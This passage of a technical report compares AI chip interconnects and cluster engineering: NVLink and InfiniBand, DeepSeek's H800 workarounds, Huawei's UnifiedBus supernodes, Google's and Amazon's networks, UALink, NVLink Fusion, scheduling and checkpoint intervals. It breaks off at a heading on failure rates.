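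Real clusters take less than 5.6 seconds because GPUs in the same server can share their network cards. *Symphony* (2026) explains that communication software sets up several rings at once, each with its own card. In a server with eight cards, each ring carries an eighth of the gradients, which travel between the server's GPUs over NVLink and leave through that ring's card. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that 64 GPUs connected this way would exchange the same 140 GB in 0.69 seconds. A fast scale-up network therefore speeds up exchanges between servers as well as within them.

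The formula leaves out the delay before each transfer begins. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) adds a term for it that grows with the number of steps. In a ring of 2,048 chips with a delay of 6 microseconds per step, the delays add up to about 25 milliseconds. That adds little to 5.6 seconds, but sending 50 MB around the ring would otherwise take only 2 milliseconds. For small messages, the software therefore arranges the chips in a tree, where a sum needs only about 11 steps up and 11 down.

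### Hiding the traffic behind calculation

Engineers can hide much of the remaining communication time by sending data while the chips calculate. The most common way to do this, sharding, also saves memory. In ordinary data parallelism, every chip stores the running averages for all the parameters. With sharding, each of the n chips stores only 1/n of the averages and updates the matching parameters.

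*SCAPE* (2026) describes splitting the all-reduce into two halves. In the first, a reduce-scatter, each chip receives the summed gradients for its own share of the parameters, then updates those parameters. In the second, an all-gather, the chips send one another the updated parameters. The total traffic stays the same, but the halves can run at different times. The chips can send gradients during the backward pass, as each layer finishes, and parameters during the next forward pass, just before each layer needs them.

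In the slow case, with 50 GB/s per chip and no shared cards, each half of the exchange takes 2.8 seconds. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so the 4.3 seconds of calculation divide into roughly 2.9 and 1.4. Nearly all of the gradient traffic can run during the backward pass, but only half of the parameter traffic can run during the forward pass. With this overlap, the step takes 5.7 seconds at best, instead of nearly 10.

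Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes more than 1,000 GB of memory, so engineers must also split the parameters across chips. The chips then have to gather each layer's parameters again for the backward pass, which increases network traffic by half.

### Why tensor and expert parallelism need the fastest links

Overlap does little for tensor parallelism, because the next operation cannot start until the sum arrives. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token, like Meta's Llama 3 70B, and that eight GPUs share each layer and together process 32,768 tokens per step. Each step requires 320 sums, each covering 0.54 GB of activations, so each GPU sends about 300 GB. At 450 GB/s this adds 0.67 seconds to the 4.3 seconds of calculation, but at 50 GB/s it adds 6 seconds. Engineers therefore nearly always keep tensor parallelism within the scale-up network.

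The 0.67-second estimate is optimistic. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), the H100's NVLink reaches about 370 GB/s in practice on very large messages, but only about 150 GB/s on messages of about 58 MB, a more typical size. At 150 GB/s, the 300 GB would take 2 seconds. A rival's link with a lower rated speed could therefore be closer to NVLink than the specifications suggest if it has less delay on small messages, or further behind if it has more.

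Expert parallelism benefits from fast links in both training and inference. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast DeepSeek's V3 model could answer a user if communication were the only limit. In each layer, a chip with 32 tokens sends each token to nine experts and gets the results back, a total of about 6 MB. Transferring this data takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s and 6.7 microseconds at 900 GB/s, the one-way link speed of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over 61 layers, the faster links raise the limit from 67 tokens per second to about 1,200. The DeepSeek engineers stress that the second figure is purely theoretical, and computation would slow any real system.

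The higher speed applies only if the chips holding the experts are in the same scale-up group. A model with hundreds of experts rarely fits on eight GPUs, so its tokens have to cross the slower network. A group of 72 can hold many more experts, so the group's size matters nearly as much as the speed of its links.

### Nvidia's networks and the purchase of Mellanox

Nvidia introduced NVLink in 2016 to connect GPUs directly instead of through the server's ordinary processor. In 2018 it added NVSwitch, a switch chip that lets any GPU in the group send data to any other at full speed. The table shows the last three generations, based on Nvidia's NVLink page. Nvidia advertises the combined speed of both directions, so the table's figures for each GPU are half the advertised ones.

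| Generation | One-way speed per GPU (GB/s) | Largest standard group | Total for that group, both directions (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 450 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 900 | 72 | 130 |
| Rubin | 1,800 | 72 | 260 |

Nine NVLink switches connect the 72 GPUs in a rack of the Vera Rubin NVL72, the main system in Nvidia's Rubin generation, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia labels its specifications as preliminary.

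Most of Nvidia's scale-out technology came from Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in April 2020 for about $7 billion. Mellanox was the leading maker of InfiniBand equipment, which supercomputers had used for years, and also made Ethernet switches and network cards. Its cards could read and write another server's memory without involving that server's processor. The purchase gave Nvidia control of the whole path from one GPU to another, including the card, the switch and the software.

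InfiniBand avoids losing data because a sender transmits only when the next switch has room. More companies make Ethernet equipment, but ordinary Ethernet switches drop data when overloaded. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, a tiny message took 3.7 microseconds to cross several InfiniBand switches and 5.6 microseconds to cross the Ethernet equivalent. They also note that InfiniBand costs considerably more and that its switches usually have 64 ports, compared with 128 for Ethernet. Spectrum-X is Nvidia's attempt to make Ethernet behave more like InfiniBand, using switches and network cards designed to work together.

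Nvidia's datasheet lists both Quantum-X800 InfiniBand and Spectrum-X Ethernet for Vera Rubin systems. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, says the InfiniBand version supports up to 41,000 GPUs and the Ethernet version up to 128,000. The trade site Hashrate Index reports that the network card provides 1.6 terabits per second, or 200 GB/s, for each GPU. That is a ninth of the one-way NVLink speed. The ratio was the same for the H100, so Nvidia's customers still have good reason to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

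NCCL is the library that runs the exchanges. When PyTorch calls for an all-reduce, NCCL detects how the GPUs, network cards and switches are connected, then selects rings, trees or another method according to the size of the message. It also selects one of three ways to pass data from chip to chip. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares them. The first achieves nearly the full speed of the link but takes about 6 microseconds per step. The second takes only 1 microsecond but achieves 25 to 50% of the link's speed. The third achieves about 95% at 2 microseconds, but data could be corrupted if the hardware splits or reorders a 128-byte write, so NCCL turns this option off where it cannot rule that out.

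Some of Nvidia's switches can also do the adding. In a ring, each chip sends almost twice as much data as it holds, first to compute the sums and then to share them. With SHARP, a technology that originated at Mellanox, each chip sends its data to the switch once, and the switch adds everything up and sends back the result. This should halve the time, but *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* puts the practical gain at only about 30%.

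### What is hard to copy

The interface to NCCL is easy to copy. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* explains that AMD's library, RCCL, uses the same names and meanings for its operations as NCCL, so PyTorch code is largely portable. Making those operations fast and reliable is harder.

Building the links is a problem of physics and manufacturing. A Rubin GPU sends 14.4 trillion bits per second over NVLink. If one bit in a trillion were wrong, each GPU would send about 14 errors per second, so the circuits have to detect and repair errors without noticeably slowing the traffic. At these speeds an electrical signal fades within a metre or two of copper cable, which is one reason Nvidia puts each group of 72 GPUs in a single rack. Larger groups need optical links, which use more power than copper and rely on lasers that can fail.

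A switch chip has to receive dozens of data streams and pass each one on without delaying the others. Each NVLink switch in a Vera Rubin rack handles 28 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware. A rival also needs a factory that can make such a chip. Making switch chips is less of an obstacle for the scale-out network, because Broadcom, an American chipmaker, sells fast Ethernet switch chips to anyone allowed to buy them.

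Congestion is harder to manage in training than in most data-centre traffic because the chips all send at once. Ethernet switches normally use a fixed formula to assign each stream to a path. If the formula puts two 50 GB/s streams on the same 50 GB/s link, each gets 25 GB/s, even if another link is idle. A ring is only as fast as its slowest link, so one such collision can double the time the whole all-reduce takes.

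Zhao and colleagues saw severe congestion of this kind in their Ethernet tests. They recommend adaptive routing, in which the switches spread the data over whichever paths are free. The data can then arrive out of order, so a switch with adaptive routing is of limited use without a network card that can put the data in the right place.

The libraries reflect years of tuning for particular arrangements of chips and switches. NCCL is open source, so rivals can read its code, but Hu and colleagues describe its internal design as largely opaque, even though three of the nine researchers worked for Nvidia. NCCL's methods for SHARP and NVSwitch are useless on hardware that lacks those technologies. A rival with a different network has to find its own best method for each message size and number of chips.

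NCCL is not the best library for every task, so rivals have room to compete. Hu and colleagues point out that its basic building blocks suit rings and trees better than all-to-all exchanges. DeepSeek wrote its own library, DeepEP, for expert parallelism. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) explains that Meta wrote another, NCCLX, because existing methods ran into throughput and latency problems at very large scale. A strong engineering team can therefore replace this part of Nvidia's system. But both companies built their libraries on Nvidia GPUs with working links, and could compare their results with NCCL's.

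Finally, someone has to test all the parts together. A fault in a cable, a switch's firmware or the library can look the same to the user, because training slows or stops in each case. Nvidia can reproduce the fault on its own equipment and change any of these parts, while a customer with four suppliers may first have to find out which one is responsible. Many faults also appear only on thousands of chips, so a rival needs large clusters, or customers willing to let it find them on theirs. This advantage is probably the hardest to overcome with money alone, although a rival that designs its own chips, switches and software can eventually build it too.

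### How DeepSeek worked around the H800

DeepSeek's experience shows how far software can make up for slow connections between chips. The company trained V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links to comply with US export rules. Its NVLink ran at 200 GB/s in each direction instead of 450, and DeepSeek's engineers achieved about 160. Each server also had eight InfiniBand cards running at the usual 50 GB/s each, and the engineers achieved about 40 GB/s per card.

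DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when training V3. In the 70-billion-parameter example, tensor-parallel traffic would take about 1.9 seconds per step at 160 GB/s, compared with 0.8 seconds at the 370 GB/s that an H100 achieves. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company instead split the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Expert traffic therefore had to cross the InfiniBand network between servers, and communication took about as long as computation.

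DeepSeek reduced this traffic by changing the model. V3 has 256 experts in each such layer, 32 per server, and sends every token to eight of them. Those eight could each be in a different server, so the engineers limited each token to four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then delivers it to the right GPUs there. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the traffic in that direction again.

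The engineers developed a schedule called DualPipe to hide the remaining traffic. It feeds pieces of the batch into the pipeline from both ends, so each GPU always has two pieces in progress and can calculate on one while it exchanges tokens for the other. According to the technical report, this can hide the expert and pipeline traffic completely. In a later measurement, GPUs were still idle in pipeline bubbles for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each step.

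These workarounds had drawbacks. Up to 20 of each GPU's cores handled communication instead of the model's calculations. An H100 has 132 cores, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a guide by Google engineers, and if the H800 has the same number, 20 cores is about 15% of the total. DualPipe also stores two copies of the parameters, though DeepSeek says this takes little extra memory because the experts are spread over so many GPUs. The routing rule sometimes prevents a token from going to the experts that suit it best. The engineers also tuned their communication kernels with custom PTX instructions, which run only on Nvidia's GPUs, so working around a restricted Nvidia chip made their code more dependent on Nvidia.

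Zhao and colleagues report an MFU of about 44%, or 39% if they count only the part of the attention calculation that the model needs. Both figures are good for a cluster with reduced links, but they overstate how fully the chips were used. DeepSeek measured them against the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, while V3 did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so it is unclear how much the slower NVLink slowed training. Some of the 20 cores would have handled communication on an H100 too, because the experts would still have been on different servers.

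DeepSeek saved money on its scale-out network by building eight separate networks, one for each GPU position in a server, which needed two layers of switches instead of three. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. In tests, the design was as fast as a single network connecting the same GPUs. That speed depended partly on a feature of Nvidia's NCCL software that passes data over NVLink to the GPU on the right network.

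The H800 cluster's InfiniBand links were as fast as an H100 cluster's, and DeepSeek's method would have worked much less well with slower ones. Communication already took about as long as calculation, so DualPipe, which overlaps the two, had almost no room for slower communication. If the InfiniBand cards had been half as fast, the expert traffic would have taken about twice as long as the calculation, and each training step would have taken roughly twice as long even with perfect overlap.

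## The networks that compete with Nvidia's

DeepSeek could train V3 with a slower NVLink because everything else in its network still came from Nvidia. A company that gives up Nvidia's GPUs normally has to find another way to connect its chips. Huawei, Google, Amazon and AMD have each built a scale-up network. The table gives the makers' figures, with speeds in one direction. For comparison, a standard NVLink group has 72 GPUs, and each GPU gets 900 GB/s in the Blackwell generation and 1,800 GB/s in the Rubin generation.

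| System | Largest group | Speed per chip (GB/s) | How the chips are joined | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | Nearly 400 | Two levels of switches | In use |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 announced | About 1,000 | Switches and optical links | In use, apparently in smaller groups |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | 4,096 | About 1,100 planned | Switches and optical links | Announced for 2027 chips |
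| Google Ironwood (TPUv7) | 9,216 | 600 | Direct links and optical switches | In use |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 64 | 640 | Direct links | In use |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 | About 1,280 | Switches | In use |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 1,800 | Ethernet switches | First deliveries planned for late 2026 |

### UnifiedBus and CloudMatrix384

UnifiedBus (UB) is Huawei's counterpart to NVLink, but it also connects ordinary processors, memory and storage drives. According to a Huawei press release reproduced in *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters* (Baldock, 2026), UB replaces more than ten older protocols and cuts the round-trip time between chips from 7 microseconds to 2. UB also gives all the memory in a supernode a single set of addresses, so a chip can read another chip's memory much as it reads its own.

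CloudMatrix384 is the UnifiedBus system with the best public documentation. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The paper is by employees of Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers. The system has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors in 48 servers. Twelve racks hold the servers, and four more hold only switches.

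Each server has seven switch chips, which connect to a second level of 112 switch chips in the separate racks. That makes 448 switch chips for 384 accelerators. The second level can carry all the traffic the servers can send, so in principle no group of accelerators has to wait for another.

CloudMatrix384 has three networks. The UB network handles scale-up traffic within the supernode. A second network, which uses Ethernet, connects the accelerators to other supernodes. A third connects the servers to storage, management software and users. Huawei eventually wants to merge the second and third, but kept them apart so that existing software would work.

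Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *StrataCL*, found a larger gap on the same kind of system. They measured 170 GB/s and 0.7 microseconds within a server, and 150 GB/s and 2.1 microseconds between servers, a bandwidth loss of about 12%. Several of them also work for Huawei, which makes the less flattering result more credible. Even so, 150 GB/s for each of a chip's two dies is several times what a standard 50 GB/s network card provides.

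*StrataCL* also casts doubt on the 540 GB/s that Blablová and Rahman listed as the 910C's bandwidth to other chips, because Hu, Qin and colleagues give the same figure for the link between the chip's own two dies.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues tested the supernode by running DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3. They used 96 chips to read prompts and 160 to write answers. Those 160 chips have 320 dies, so each die could hold a single expert. Of the 320 experts, 256 were distinct, 32 were copies of an expert that every token uses, and 32 were extra copies to share the load of heavily used experts.

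They compared their results with figures that other teams had published for Nvidia's chips:

| System | Reading prompts (tokens per second per chip) | Writing answers (tokens per second per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

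Huawei's 910C produced about 90% as much as the H100, both when reading prompts and when writing answers. The paper emphasises output per unit of peak arithmetic, which is about 17% higher for the 910C. This measure makes the 910C look better than it is at writing answers, because memory bandwidth usually limits that stage more than arithmetic does, and the two chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth. The paper's abstract also gives a higher speed for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, but this is a projection that assumes the load is spread perfectly evenly across the experts.

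The comparison was not controlled, since the H100 handled larger batches and took slightly longer per token (55.6 milliseconds compared with 49.4). For both chips, the engineers assumed the model would accept 70% of the tokens guessed by speculative decoding. The comparison also covers only one response speed, about 50 milliseconds per token. When Zuo and colleagues required a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, output per chip fell from 1,943 tokens per second to 538.

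The network itself performed well. With experts spread over 256 dies, sending tokens to them took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on 256 H800s, and collecting their results took 149, compared with 360. But the H800s exchanged this data over InfiniBand, since their NVLink joins only eight GPUs. The test therefore shows the value of a large scale-up group, not that UnifiedBus is better than NVLink. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack would have been a more demanding comparison.

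The software also used the network less effectively in larger groups of dies. Going from 8 dies to 256 cut the speed at which each die sent tokens to the experts from 71 to 54 GB/s. Zuo and colleagues call this a bottleneck and leave it for future work.

### More chips instead of faster ones

Huawei builds large supernodes partly because it cannot get chips made with the most advanced manufacturing processes. Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, said that China would lag in these processes for a long time (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). Joining more chips makes up for some of the difference. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 had a peak 16-bit performance of about 300,000 TFLOP/s, compared with 180,000 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The Huawei system also had about 3.6 times as much accelerator memory.

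SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system drew 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's rack. With both running at peak speed, Huawei's used about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Estimates for Huawei's systems range from about two to four times as much energy for the same output, partly because of differences in utilization. If the Ascends ran at an MFU of 30% and Nvidia's GPUs at 40%, the ratio would rise from 2.3 to about 3.1.

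Electricity is still a fairly small part of the cost. At an illustrative $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, a CloudMatrix384 running all year would use about $390,000 of electricity, while the system costs several million dollars. Power is a more serious problem where the grid cannot supply a large new data centre, but China has been adding generating capacity much faster than the United States.

Chip supply is probably a tighter limit. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei needs about 3.2 Ascend 910Cs to match the peak speed of one Blackwell GPU, and each 910C needs dies and fast memory that are scarce in China. The gap widens in the next generation. Notebookcheck lists a peak 8-bit speed of 8 million TFLOP/s for an Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips and 1.2 million for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs, so Huawei would need about 17 chips to match one Nvidia GPU.

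Large groups also have more parts that can fail. Huawei's supernode fills 16 racks, so it needs optical links. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 optical modules in it, the devices that convert electrical signals into light and back. If a module lasted a million hours on average (an illustrative figure), one would fail somewhere in the supernode about every six days.

### The Ascend 950 and 960 systems

In September 2025, Huawei announced plans for two much larger supernodes, the Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips and the Atlas 960 with 15,488 (Huawei, 2025). Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that the full Atlas 950 would need 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres of floor space.

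The supernodes described a year later were smaller. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026) that the new generation raised the maximum from 1,024 chips to 4,096. The 1,024-chip version may be the largest that customers use rather than the limit of the design. At the announced speed per chip, a 1,024-chip supernode would have a peak of about 1 million TFLOP/s, slightly less than one Vera Rubin rack.

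DeepSeek and Huawei have worked with an even smaller group, a supernode of 128 Ascend 950 chips, which is the smallest efficient setup for DeepInfer. Techzine reports that the Atlas 950 has 64 chips per cabinet. At that density the supernode would fill two cabinets, so a company does not need a hall full of equipment to serve DeepSeek's models.

The Atlas 960E, announced in September 2026, has the same peak speed as the full Atlas 950 with half as many chips. It also connects them with near-packaged optics, which shorten the copper path by converting electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the chip. According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 of these optical engines replace 48,000 ordinary modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs without a fault. The power saving is about 134 watts per chip. The claim about faults is plausible, because among 48,000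 modules with the same million-hour life, one would fail about every 21 hours.

Huawei announced this system before releasing the chips for it. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that the training chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Huawei promises 2.3 times the training performance of the Atlas 950, according to NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026). The comparison is probably per chip, since the Ascend 960 has about twice the peak speed of the 950. Channeltrends' *Huawei chce propojit milion AI procesorů* (2026) describes longer-term plans to join supernodes into clusters of 512,000 chips, and later a million.

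The systems that customers already have are mostly from the older 384-chip generation. CGTN (2025) reported more than 300 of these at over 20 customers in September 2025. A year later the number had passed 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). NDTV Profit gives the 1,000 figure for the Atlas 950, which seems to be a mistake. All these counts come from Huawei. If every system were full size, 1,000 of them would contain 384,000 chips. Huawei's own cloud business uses these supernodes to serve models to customers, as described in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

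### What software must know about a supernode

Software written for ordinary clusters can waste much of a supernode's speed. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Huawei, address this problem for sharded training in *HyperParallel-FSDP*. They start from the fact that links inside a supernode are roughly ten times as fast as those between supernodes.

Their software keeps one full copy of the model in each supernode and divides it among the chips there, so chips gather parameters only over the fast network and use the slow one just to combine gradients. Suppose two supernodes, each with 384 chips, train a model with 505 billion parameters. The gradients take up 1,010 GB, and each chip has a 50 GB/s link to the other supernode. If the software arranged all 768 chips in a single ring, the gradients would cross from one supernode to the other through one chip's link, which would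 take at least 20 seconds. If the chips first add up the gradients within each supernode, each chip ends up with 1/384 of the total, or 2.6 GB, and exchanges it with its counterpart in the other supernode. All 384 links work at once, so the exchange takes about 0.05 seconds.

The best way to package the data also differs between the two networks. PyTorch's usual sharding software copies many parameters into one large message, because starting a message on an ordinary network takes time. Inside a supernode, messages start so quickly that the copying can take more time than it saves. Sun and colleagues therefore send parameters separately within a supernode and combine messages only between supernodes. They also let the backward pass continue during slow transfers and wait for them once at the end.

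On 16 dies, training steps were 29.7% shorter than with PyTorch's own sharding software, and on 128 dies they were 25.5% shorter than with Nvidia's Megatron. The model's error stayed almost identical to the baseline's over 1,000 steps. Sun and colleagues then ran a model with 505 billion parameters on 384 chips, where sharding traffic took up only 2.9% of each step. But 384 chips make exactly one supernode, so this run probably did not test the slower network between supernodes. It also included no comparison with competing software.

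Communication libraries need similar changes. Hu, Qin and colleagues found that when chips inside CloudMatrix384 passed 64-kilobyte messages around a ring, the waits between steps took about 77% of the time. Exchanging data directly between all the chips was up to 4.5 times faster, but the ring was faster for messages above 16 megabytes. Huawei's HCCL library also copied data into its own buffers before sending it, which their StrataCL library avoids. StrataCL raised inference throughput by 1.9 times in one production workload and made training steps up to 1.4 times faster. Gains this large suggest that Huawei's standard software still left much of the network's speed unused more than a year after CloudMatrix384's launch.

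Communication also takes processing power away from the model, as it did on DeepSeek's H800s. A 910C die needed 24 of its 48 vector cores, which handle most work other than matrix multiplication, to reach 95% of the network's peak speed. StrataCL can instead use a separate copying unit for transfers.

### Google's and Amazon's networks

Google avoids most switches by linking each TPU directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect, forming a torus. This layout suits the ring method better than all-to-all traffic, because data for a distant chip has to pass through many others.

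For example, Google could arrange all 9,216 Ironwood chips as a 16 × 24 × 24 torus. A message to a random chip would travel six steps on average along each of the two longer dimensions. Each chip has two 100 GB/s links along each dimension, so it could send at most about 33 GB/s of all-to-all traffic. In a 4 × 4 × 4 block of 64 chips, the average is one step along each dimension and the limit is 200 GB/s. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep expert parallelism within small parts of the torus.

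Copper cables connect the chips within each block of 64, and optical switches connect the blocks. Small mirrors in these switches direct light from one fibre to another without converting it into electricity or reading the data. The switches use little power, but their mirrors take milliseconds to move, so operators set the paths before a job starts. If a block fails, they can turn the mirrors to connect a working one in its place. In a 2023 paper on the earlier TPU v4, Google's engineers reported that the optical equipment accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power. These figures are Google's own, but the company has used such networks for several generations of chips.

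Amazon started with a similar design. NeuronLink joins 64 Trainium2 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus spread over four servers. Trainium3 instead connects up to 144 chips through switches, which makes all-to-all exchanges faster. Amazon's own Ethernet-based network joins these groups into larger clusters, whose main outside user is Anthropic. Google and Amazon design their own chips, networks and software and run the finished clusters, so they can find large-scale faults without relying on customers' clusters.

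### UALink, Ultra Ethernet and AMD's racks

AMD has fewer clusters of its own, so it has backed open standards. One is UALink, a standard for scale-up networks that AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others began developing in 2024. The first full specification, published in April 2025, lets up to 1,024 accelerators read and write one another's memory through switches that any company may make.

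Ultra Ethernet, a standard for the scale-out network, was first released in June 2025. The sender spreads data over all available paths to avoid the collisions of ordinary Ethernet. The receiving card accepts the packets in any order, and the sender resends only the lost ones.

Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs, is AMD's first rack with a scale-up network as large as Nvidia's. Dedicated UALink switches were not ready in time, so Helios sends UALink messages through Ethernet switches based on Broadcom's chips. For traffic between racks, it uses network cards that support Ultra Ethernet. On paper, each GPU's scale-up links are as fast as those on Nvidia's Rubin.

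In early 2026 SemiAnalysis predicted that mass production of Helios would not begin until 2027, while AMD insisted that deliveries would start in the second half of 2026. Even if AMD was right, Helios will reach customers a decade after NVLink came into use in 2016, and those customers will be the first to find the faults that appear only in a rack-scale network. AMD should learn of many such faults from OpenAI and Oracle, which have both ordered GPUs of this generation.

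### Nvidia licenses NVLink

In May 2025 Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their own chips to NVLink. Nvidia supplies the design of the circuits that send and receive data, and the other company builds them into its processor or accelerator. The chip can then use Nvidia's switches and racks. At launch, the programme was for systems that combined a company's own processors with Nvidia's GPUs, or its own accelerators with Nvidia's processors.

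A chip designer that joins NVLink Fusion can skip years of work on links, switches and racks, but it has to buy switches from Nvidia and depends on Nvidia for each new generation. A customer can replace Nvidia's GPUs without rebuilding the rest of its data centre, and Nvidia still earns some revenue from it. Nvidia therefore makes its GPUs easier for some customers to replace in order to strengthen the hold of its network.

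UALink probably suffers most from NVLink Fusion. A switch chip costs a great deal to design, so its maker needs many buyers to recover the money. Amazon sits on UALink's board, yet it said in December 2025 that its Trainium4 chip would support NVLink Fusion. Every large customer that makes this choice leaves fewer buyers for UALink switches. US export controls leave Chinese designers little prospect of using NVLink Fusion for their most powerful chips, so they have to develop their own links or follow an open standard.

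### China's competing standards

Chinese companies have not agreed on one link. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) reports that Huawei published the specification of UnifiedBus 2.0 in September 2025 so that other companies could build compatible equipment. Alibaba has promoted ALink, which follows UALink for data. Tencent and ByteDance have backed designs based on Ethernet, China Mobile has its own standard, OISA, and the chipmaker Hygon has opened its own link to partners. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, including Huawei, Lenovo and Sugon, showed a supernode.

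The split raises some costs, because engineers have to tune the communication library separately for each network and makers of switch chips have fewer customers for each design. Cloud companies with several makes of chip cannot combine them in one scale-up group. Rival companies may also hesitate to adopt UnifiedBus, since Huawei controls it and sells competing chips.

But nobody seems to have measured how much this division slows Chinese makers. The American industry is also divided between NVLink, UALink, and Google's and Amazon's designs. A training job normally uses one make of chip, so it does not need a link that works across makes, and designs based on Ethernet can share many parts. The number of chips a company sells probably matters more. Huawei can spread the cost of its own network over many customers, whereas the much smaller Cambricon has more to gain from a shared one.

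## Keeping thousands of chips working on one job

When 16,000 chips exchange results at every training step and one fails, the rest soon have to stop and wait for its results. Orchestration is the work of assigning chips to jobs, monitoring them, and recovering when some fail. Nvidia owns several of the main orchestration tools. A company that switches to other chips has to do the same work, often with less help from the chipmaker.

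### Reserving, placing and testing the chips

A scheduler is a program that queues jobs and decides which chips each one gets. The two most common in AI are Slurm, an open-source program that began on government supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which Google created to run online services.

A training job can start only when it has all its chips. Suppose two jobs each need 800 of a cluster's 1,000 chips. A scheduler that hands out free chips one at a time might give each job 500, and both would wait forever. Slurm avoids this by reserving all of a job's chips at once. Kubernetes originally placed each part of a job separately, so operators of training clusters usually add a scheduler that reserves chips for all the parts together, such as Nvidia's KAI Scheduler.

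The scheduler also has to account for the network when it chooses chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that fills several buildings, where a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building and sends only data-parallel gradients between buildings, because that traffic tolerates delay best. A scheduler for Huawei's supernodes or Google's torus needs a different map of the network but can follow the same principle of sending the most delay-tolerant traffic over the slowest links.

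Operators should test their servers before a job starts. *SIGMA* (2025) describes how Microsoft engineers ran about 2,000 accelerators of a new, unnamed type. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any calculation began, which suggested that some servers were already faulty. The engineers now test every server and let the scheduler use only those that pass.

### How often to save

If chips fail independently, a cluster's mean time between failures is a single chip's mean time between failures divided by the number of chips. If each chip averages 50,000 hours (nearly six years) between failures, a cluster of 16,384 chips fails about every 3 hours.

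To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, the running averages and the position in the training text. After a failure, the job goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats, on average, half an interval's work. If saving takes s minutes, the interval is t, restarting takes R and the cluster's mean time between failures is M, then

$$\text{share of time lost} \approx \frac{s}{t} + \frac{t}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

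Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$t = \sqrt{2sM}$$

If each save takes one minute and failures come 183 minutes apart, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then take up about 10% of the time, split evenly, and a ten-minute restart after each failure adds more than 5%. If the chips were half as reliable, the best interval would be 13.5 minutes, and saving and repeated work would take up 15%. This loss grows by only about 40% when reliability halves, because the operator can save more often.

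Saving checkpoints faster greatly reduces the loss. The software can copy the checkpoint to the servers' ordinary memory, then write it to disk in the background while training continues. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates a loss of roughly 1% in an example where a save takes 2.5 seconds and the best interval between saves is about 4 minutes. The formula gives about 2% with a failure every 3 hours, because it also counts the repeated work. Both figures are far below 10%, and restart time becomes the larger problem.

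### Failure rates in real clusters

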